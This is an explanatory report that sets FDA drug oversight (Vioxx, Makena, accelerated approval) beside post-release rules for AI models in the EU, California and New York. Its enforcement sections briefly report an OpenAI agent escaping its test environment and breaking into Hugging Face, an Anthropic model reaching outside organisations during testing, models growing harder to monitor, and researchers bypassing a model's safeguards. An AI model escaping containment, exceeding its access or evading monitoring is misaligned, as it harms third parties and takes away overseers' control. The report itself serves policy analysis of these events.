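The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with products that turn out worse than their early tests suggested, and it handles them through two separate systems. *Safety surveillance* covers every drug on sale and looks for harms that the trials before approval missed. *Accelerated approval* covers a few hundred drugs that the FDA approved because they improved a stand-in measure of patient benefit. The manufacturer must run a *confirmatory trial* to check whether the drug helps patients. Congress strengthened surveillance in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn, and accelerated approval in 2022, after a run of late trials and disputed decisions.

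### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after the FDA approved it. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was gentler. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. If the two drugs had carried the same risk of heart attack, a split at least this uneven against Vioxx would have occurred by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

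VIGOR had no placebo group, so its fivefold difference in heart attacks could mean either that Vioxx was causing them or that naproxen was preventing them. The trial's report, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. For that to be the whole explanation, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. A 2004 analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the observational studies and found that naproxen prevented about 14%, which would explain a ratio of only 1.16 between the two groups' heart attack rates. Even the most generous estimate, 25%, would explain a ratio of only 1.33, and the lowest ratio compatible with VIGOR was 1.68.

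The report also left out three heart attacks, all in people taking Vioxx. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the report's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. With 17 heart attacks instead of 20, the ratio fell from 5 to 4.25. The omission also supported a misleading conclusion that the danger was different for the few patients who already had a medical reason to take aspirin. The editors learned of the missing cases in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed that the heart attacks had happened too late to include. They learned otherwise in 2005 from a memo that lawyers obtained by subpoena.

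*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) recounts that over the same period Merck was marketing Vioxx aggressively and asking the FDA to approve it for rheumatoid arthritis. An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001. The agency could not order Merck to change the drug's label, but it could negotiate a change or start proceedings to take the drug off the market. It negotiated, and the label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002.

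By the end of 2000, the randomised trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. Another year of trials changed the estimate only slightly, to 2.24. The 2004 analysis concluded that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier. The analysis was done in hindsight, but it required only trials that were complete at the time and an ordinary method for combining them.

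Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, ended the argument. It had 2,586 patients, half of them on placebo. According to *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004), 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the comparison group was taking placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, 46 months after the VIGOR report appeared. About two million people were taking it at the time, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*.

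Estimates of the harm vary widely. According to the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform (2005), FDA drug safety official David Graham told the Senate that Vioxx had caused heart attacks or strokes in between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, based on applying APPROVe's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients to all 80 million people who ever took the drug. That figure is probably far too high, because many users took Vioxx briefly and the same study found a raised risk only after three months of continuous use.

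In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, to settle most of the American lawsuits. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to end a federal investigation of its marketing, and it pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

While the painkiller Vioxx was on sale, the FDA relied mainly on doctors, patients and companies to report side effects. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Vioxx's harm was especially hard to detect this way because heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor treating a 74-year-old for one has little reason to suspect the drug. Voluntary reports work much better for a strange, rare illness that appears soon after the first dose.

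Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether British family doctors' records would have shown the problem sooner. They compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. In this comparison, a statistically significant rise in risk appeared after three years of sales. They also compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with that patient's prescriptions in earlier periods, and there a signal appeared after two years.

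The self-comparison probably exaggerates the risk. While use of a new drug is growing, a patient is more likely to be taking it in the latest period than in an earlier one, whether or not it does any harm. The self-comparison put the risk at 3.9 times normal after two years but 1.8 times over the full five, and the comparison with other patients put it at 1.2. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for. In 2001 the records would mainly have been useful as a check on VIGOR, since researchers could have used them to test the naproxen explanation without another trial.

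Congress told the FDA to build a system for such checks in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The law set targets of access to records on 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012, according to Wechsler in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive. In the resulting system, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same program from the FDA, and return the counts. Sentinel can count how many people took a drug, which voluntary reports cannot show. But insurance records contain little about smoking, diet or drugs bought without a prescription, so a difference between users and non-users may have causes other than the drug.

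The law followed three years of inquiries. *Drug Safety* (2006), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described disagreements within the FDA over what to do about drugs already on sale and called for better decision-making. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007) found that the FDA's critics broadly agreed its approach needed significant change but differed on what was wrong.

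The 2007 act also gave the FDA powers stronger than negotiation but short of a ban. The agency can order a company to study a serious risk, but only if volunteered reports and Sentinel are insufficient to assess it, and it can demand a clinical trial only if a cheaper kind of study would also be insufficient. It can order a label change. The company has 30 days to propose wording or object, and after a short negotiation the FDA can impose its own wording. The agency can also restrict distribution, for example to doctors with special training.

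In 2007 a cardiologist in Cleveland reported that the diabetes drug Avandia raised the risk of heart attacks. According to The Scientist, an FDA committee accepted the finding but voted to keep the drug on sale with the strictest warning. In 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs. Three years later it decided to lift most of the restrictions, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard treatment. The FDA had acted on disputed evidence, and a ban would have been much harder to reverse than these restrictions. Nearly a decade after Vioxx, critics quoted by The Scientist still thought the monitoring of approved drugs had not improved.

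### Makena

Accelerated approval began in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for trials to finish. Under it, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The CAST trial of heart-rhythm drugs had shown a few years earlier that such a measure can mislead, so a trial to confirm the benefit is an essential condition of approval.

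The FDA approved Makena this way in February 2011, for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those who received weekly injections gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA judged that later births would probably mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women. In March 2019 the manufacturer announced that the trial had failed. Births before 35 weeks were about as common with the drug (11.0%) as without it (11.5%), and serious problems in newborns were also about as common (5.6% with the drug and 5.0% without it).

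The FDA did not remove Makena until 6 April 2023, 49 months later.

| Period | Length | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 months | FDA staff reviewed the trial, and outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre then proposed it. |
| October 2020 to October 2022 | 24 months | The manufacturer asked for a public hearing, and both sides prepared for it. |
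| October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months | The hearing took place and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The two sides could file further arguments until March, and the FDA's leaders then decided. |

Covis, which had bought the manufacturer, argued that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. Most of the participants lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the earlier trial. Makena's approval had contributed to this, because few American women would risk receiving a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. The objection was a fair reason to want another trial, but it was not evidence that Makena worked. In its announcement, the FDA called it tragic that researchers had found no effective treatment, and said that a drug whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not keep its approval.

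Doctors kept prescribing Makena throughout the dispute. It was on the market for twelve years, about a third of them after the trial had failed. Its side effects included blood clots and depression. Fortune (2023) describes it as the first drug that the FDA formally forced off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, companies had agreed to withdraw their drugs, or the FDA had withdrawn approval for one use and left the others, as with the cancer drug Avastin in 2011.

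### How the confirmatory trials turn out

Some researchers count drugs and others count each approved use, so no single count covers everything. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals by its drug centre up to June 2025. The table gives the outcomes in two broad counts. The figures from Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, are taken from a summary by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). The cancer figures come from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025).

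| Count | Approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research: all diseases, to December 2024 | 344 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| Tibau and colleagues: cancer uses approved 1992 to 2022, as of August 2024 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |

Among the cancer uses that had reached an outcome, 23% ended in withdrawal. This shows roughly how often an approval did not last when it was based on a stand-in measure that experts had thought reasonably likely to hold up. It is not the rate at which trials failed, because in 9 of the 31 withdrawals the company had never produced the confirmatory data, and some drugs stay on the market after a failed trial (FDA officials call these "dangling" approvals).

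Full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a study of cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. A third of those that went on to full approval had shown no improvement in survival or quality of life. Their confirmatory trials had either used another indirect measure in place of these outcomes or lacked the means to measure them.

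Early access also has substantial benefits. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that cancer drugs approved early had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. If every company had been required to finish its trial first, many of those patients would have died before the drugs were approved.

Late trials used to be a chronic problem. A GAO review of accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2008 found that companies had completed only 64 of the 144 studies the FDA had requested, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly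 twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two big insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

The delays now seem shorter. HCPLive describes a September 2021 count of 24 overdue trial requirements, which were typically 1.8 years late. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, also found 24 in January 2026, but the median delay was about 4.6 months and only seven were more than a year late. The two teams may have counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

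A delayed confirmatory trial is a warning sign about the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. A company that doubts its drug has less reason to hurry than one with a good drug, because it can earn money from the drug until the results arrive.

Withdrawals have become more common too. On the FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals, which runs to November 2024, 23 of the 31 entries date from 2021 or later. Many doctors act before the formal decision. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that prescriptions fell after a negative trial even when the drug remained on sale for other cancers.

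### The 2022 reform

Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, was the case that prompted Congress to act. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval because the evidence that it helped patients was weak. In June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval instead, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three advisers resigned, and the manufacturer, Biogen, set the price at $56,000 a year. Biogen later abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial.

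In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The FDA's guidance counts a trial as under way if patients have begun to enrol, the target date is realistic and the company can show progress towards it. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Withdrawing approval no longer requires the kind of hearing that took up two years of the Makena case. The company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

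Some evidence supports the rule on early trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that patients become harder to recruit once they can get the drug without joining a trial. Tibau and colleagues studied cancer uses that the FDA eventually withdrew, and found that the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. That comparison rests on only 31 withdrawals, and the older approvals came from a time when everything moved more slowly. An early start also does not guarantee a quick result. PROLONG was already recruiting when the FDA approved Makena, and the result still took another eight years.

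The FDA has used the new withdrawal procedure in one contested case. In the confirmatory trial of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, more deaths occurred among patients who received it. The FDA completed the withdrawal in February 2024, seven months after proposing it, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. But the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so it had much less to gain from delay than Covis did.

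### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's recent record is uneven. It approved Ocaliva for a liver disease in 2016, and in 2024 its advisers voted that the confirmatory data did not support full approval. The agency refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw Ocaliva, and the manufacturer did. Andexxa, which reverses the effect of blood thinners, left the market that December. According to IntuitionLabs, 14.6% of patients who received Andexxa in its trial had dangerous clots, compared with 6.9% of those who received usual care. IntuitionLabs also lists the withdrawals of two cancer drugs in 2026, Xpovio in April and Tazverik in June. Tazverik was withdrawn after its confirmatory trial linked it to new blood cancers.

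The FDA was too lenient and then too abrupt with Elevidys, a gene therapy for children with a fatal muscle disease. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The FDA still gave the therapy full approval for children who could walk, and in June 2024 added accelerated approval for those who could not. Several patients then died of liver failure. In 2025 the agency bypassed its own withdrawal procedure and demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop all shipments. Parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for children who could walk. In January 2026 it formally removed the approval for children who could not.

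The FDA has already made an exception to the rule that confirmatory trials be under way at approval. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, although the drug's confirmatory trial did not have to start enrolling until early 2026. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the manufacturer had planned to pay for the trial by selling a valuable voucher that came with the approval. The exception is easy to defend for a disease this rare and a company this short of money, but the same reasoning would justify many other late trials.

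The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and questioned three of the approvals, all granted despite objections from the FDA's own reviewers or advisers. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify which applications its new internal council must review. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

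### Where AI differs from a drug

Evidence about Vioxx from any year applied to every pill, but evidence about an AI model may not apply after its developer changes or replaces it. The FDA has some experience with products that change, because another part of the 2022 law covers medical devices, including software that its makers keep retraining. A manufacturer can file a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. This could work for routine updates to a chatbot, but it is a poor fit for a new frontier model because the developer cannot list in advance everything the model will be able to do.

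The FDA approves a drug for named conditions, which allows a trial to have a defined population and outcome. Nobody can list the uses of a general chatbot. However, a developer that hosts its model can use a classifier to block one kind of request wherever it comes up, as Anthropic did with biology questions, whereas American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered.

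People who take a drug with accelerated approval are seriously ill, have few alternatives and accept the uncertainty for themselves, whereas the victims of a computer attack planned with an AI model never agreed to the risk. A trial would also fail to measure the harm to these victims, because it compares people who use a product with people who don't, and the victims could be in either group or neither. Harms to users themselves, such as dependence on a chatbot, are much closer to side effects, and medical trial methods suit them well.

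Accelerated approval also differs from an AI release in what is still uncertain. Regulators don't yet know whether the drug helps, so when Makena's trial failed, there was no known benefit to weigh against the side effects. Users of an AI model can see most of its benefit immediately, and the main uncertainty is usually how much harm it does. A bad result would arrive while millions of people still found the model useful. Vioxx is therefore the better comparison, since it did relieve pain, and the power to issue warnings or restrict use matters more than the power to withdraw.

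AI models stay on the market for much less time than drugs, and this is the hardest difference to get around. Makena was on the market for twelve years, while OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to outside developers for about five months. The FDA's fastest contested withdrawal, of Pepaxto, took seven months from the proposal. An AI regulator working at that speed would often finish after the developer had retired the model. Its decision would then matter only for successors similar enough for the old evidence to apply.

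Finally, the FDA can stop sales because companies need its permission to sell. According to the National Academies, manufacturers have had to show since 1962 that a drug is safe and effective, whereas before then the FDA had to prove harm. Governments have mostly had no such power over AI models. When the US government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes.

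### Should AI models need approval?

Arguments for giving governments that power often begin with a drug disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier AI models, compares the present with the years before that law.

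Under the proposal, a developer would need authorisation to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator and developer would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then issue a permit that set the conditions of release and the safety measures required afterwards. The scheme follows aircraft certification more closely than drug approval. One practical point in its favour is that few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator would have few applicants. Another is that the companies know far more about their models than the public does, and an approval process would make them share that knowledge. The Vioxx case supports this last point, since the missing heart attacks came to light through data that the FDA had published.

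Opponents reply that drug and aircraft regulators know what counts as passing a test. A drug trial can count deaths, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI model would help a terrorist or pursue aims of its own. A permit based on weak tests could do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise be careful. *Certified Safe* accepts much of this, and its five main challenges include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them. It also concedes that a threshold based on computing power may cover harmless models, and that a company could use an unapproved model internally.

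Delay and cost are the other main objections. The FDA created accelerated approval because its normal process was too slow for dying patients, and people who suffer for lack of a useful product rarely know whom to blame. Approval is also hardest on small companies. Forzinity's manufacturer laid off 30% of its staff after one rejection, and an AI start-up might not survive a similar setback. If only the largest developers could afford the process, the regulator would be protecting them from competition. Supporters answer that a threshold would exempt most start-ups. They also argue that without a regulator, the developer makes the same decision using the same weak tests, but with a financial interest in the result.

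Both sides can find support in the FDA's record. The agency obtained data that Merck would not have volunteered, but it approved Aduhelm and Elevidys despite its own advisers' objections or a failed trial. The weakness of current tests is the most serious argument against requiring approval for every frontier model now, but a much less serious one against powers like those Congress gave the FDA in 2007. A government can order a study, a warning or a restriction without first knowing how to certify a model as safe. The FDA usually orders a safety study after signs of possible harm appear, which is reasonable for a drug that will be on sale for years. For an AI model, a regulator would have to order the study by release day, with participants already enrolling.

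## What AI developers must now do after release

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier model law requires developers to have a safety study running on release day. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires companies with the most advanced models to keep assessing risks after release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. California requires companies to report the worst incidents quickly, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Much of the rest depends on the companies' own commitments, which they can change.

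### Who has to follow the EU's rules

The AI Act has applied in stages since August 2024, and in 2026 the EU changed some of the dates with amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for "high-risk" systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. A firm that screens job applicants with AI therefore has more than a year of extra time to comply.

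The company that built the underlying model has gained nothing from the delay. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that makers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

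The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta and the big Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Act would still bind them.

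### A forecast, a margin and a list of conditions

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues covers only the most advanced models. It requires a company to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

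An estimate like this could easily become a registered prediction. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of reaching its next tier for biological risk in the first half of 2027, 40% in the second half and 40% later. Its logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.6 if it reaches the tier in May 2027, and −ln 0.4 = 0.9 if it reaches it in October. But the Code contains no scoring rule and sets no date for comparing the estimate with what happened. At least once a year, a company must review whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it followed the framework, but it need not review whether last year's estimates were right.

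Even a perfect record on these estimates would have limited value. The tiers describe abilities, so the company is forecasting when a proxy for harm will reach a threshold, and its own tests largely determine whether that has happened. Measure 3.4 calls for more direct estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but it allows answers such as "moderate", which can't be scored for accuracy.

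The Code lets companies base their timelines on forecasts they produce together. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where the companies meet officials from the Commission's AI Office, discussed a joint forecasting exercise. The discussion seems to have led to nothing public by early December. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account of the taskforce's July meeting, covers monitoring after release and what companies may do when competitors take more risk, but does not mention the exercise.

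Measure 4.1 is more promising. A company must leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for several kinds of error, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose forecasts have often been too low by a factor of three should therefore leave a larger margin than one whose forecasts have been close. The Code gives no formula and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company could note that its past forecasts were poor and still choose a margin of 10%. The AI Office would have to ask for the past forecasts to see that this was too small, and a company that had never registered any would have little to provide.

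Before release, the company also sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement is the closest any current law or code comes to the release memo described earlier. For example, a company might write that its explanation depends on outside hackers not finding a universal jailbreak. If someone later finds one, the company has to update the report and can't easily argue that the discovery was unimportant.

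The public may never see the condition, however. Companies only have to publish a summary of the report, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out anything commercially sensitive.

### What happens when the evidence arrives

Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor their models after release and lists eleven example methods, from user feedback and bug bounties to logging that protects privacy. Companies have to consider the examples but don't have to use any particular one. The measure doesn't specify a sample size or the smallest rise in harm that monitoring should be able to detect. A company that reads 1,000 conversations a day and one that reads 50,000 could both claim to comply, although the first would take far longer to notice a rise in harm.

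The rules on outside testers are firmer. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers need that last version because they can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model is able to do the task. Companies may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A company is exempt from the access requirement if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment.

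Measure 7.6 requires companies to update a model's Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" when new evidence seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

Under the second exception, the invented chatbot company could lawfully skip its first six-monthly update, which would have been due in October, the month the replacement came out. The hospital study would still be relevant when it arrived the following spring, because Measure 2.1 requires companies to consider what they know about similar models when they identify a new model's risks. If the study undermined the safety case for the replacement, the company would have to update the replacement's report. But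 it would first have to accept that harm to people in crisis is a "systemic" risk, and companies decide this themselves for risks outside a short compulsory list.

Measure 4.2 is the most important provision, because updating a report does not protect anyone. If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act before it continues. It may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company decides whether the risk has become unacceptable, using criteria it wrote. Anyone challenging the decision would have to show that the company had misapplied those criteria or that they were unreasonable. For a model with published weights, a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

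Serious incidents have fixed deadlines under Commitment 9.

| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

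The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it.

Incident reporting works well for a hacked server, where somebody usually notices the damage and can trace it, but badly for harms that are visible only in statistics. If a study finds that 7% of heavy users became dependent on a chatbot and that 5% would have done so anyway, nobody can say which individuals the chatbot harmed, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether the finding counts as an incident. Similarly, nobody could say which individual patients had heart attacks because of the painkiller Vioxx.

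### The Commission's first cases

Since August, the European Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to a model to run its own tests, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information.

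On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, makers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened a complaints tool and a whistleblower channel. The channel may prove as useful as the requests, since employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a bad result.

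The first real dispute concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

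By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already contested that reading in October. Both companies also signed the Code, whose signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act,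 so the Commission may struggle to fine a company for breaking a promise about something the Act doesn't cover. If the lawyers are right, the EU's duties on developers begin too late for the kind of harm that METR warned about, which can occur before release.

Staffing is the other constraint. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter that Uuk summarises argues that the EU needs people who can check what companies declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations. A team of 36 could read the reports of a handful of leading developers, but it could hardly rerun the graders on each company's traffic,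 which is the check that would catch an error in the numbers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the criteria for revising it.

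Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The larger companies also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The EU may not be able to regulate this internal use, and the Californian summaries at least partly cover that gap.

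The law defines incidents narrowly. They include a catastrophe, a loss of control or theft of weights that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the clause on deception. The hospital study of people in crisis would not trigger a report, however bad its result.

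From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines figures on the incidents it receives and leaves out names. Readers will learn how many incidents companies report, but not which company has the worst record. They also won't be able to calculate an incident rate, because companies don't have to report how much people use each model.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company above the revenue threshold. The penalty is useful mainly because it applies to companies that break their own published frameworks, as well as to those that miss deadlines. A promise that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable once a company includes it in its framework. But a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, and SB 53 lets it change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons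 within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. For evidence that arrives after release, the main difference between the two laws is that New York's sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state gives officials the power to recall a model or requires developers to make predictions that outsiders could later check.

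### A recall by export order

The US federal government has no general law on recalling AI models, but it used export controls to force a recall on 12 June 2026. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the administration issued a directive suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if both people are in the United States.

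The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic later provided most of the public detail and traced the order to the Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Access began to return the next day.

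The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within a day, while the FDA's contested withdrawals take months or years. In other respects, the lack of a procedure made the recall worse. The order was poorly matched to the danger, since it would have let an American with the researchers' method keep using the models but barred a Canadian doctor asking about a drug interaction. In practice both lost access, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

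Nobody had specified in advance the conditions for restoring the models, either. Anthropic's new classifier may well have been good enough, but there was no published standard for whether it had to block the reported method 90% or 99.9% of the time, or for who should measure it. An order that required the new classifier within a week and left the rest of the service running would have dealt with the same weakness with much less disruption. The EU's list of powers includes this kind of step, as do the powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007.

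A recall like this may also discourage people from looking for flaws. The Amazon researchers did what outside testers are supposed to do, and it led to the loss of two models. The next company to find a bypass in its own model could be slower to tell anyone.

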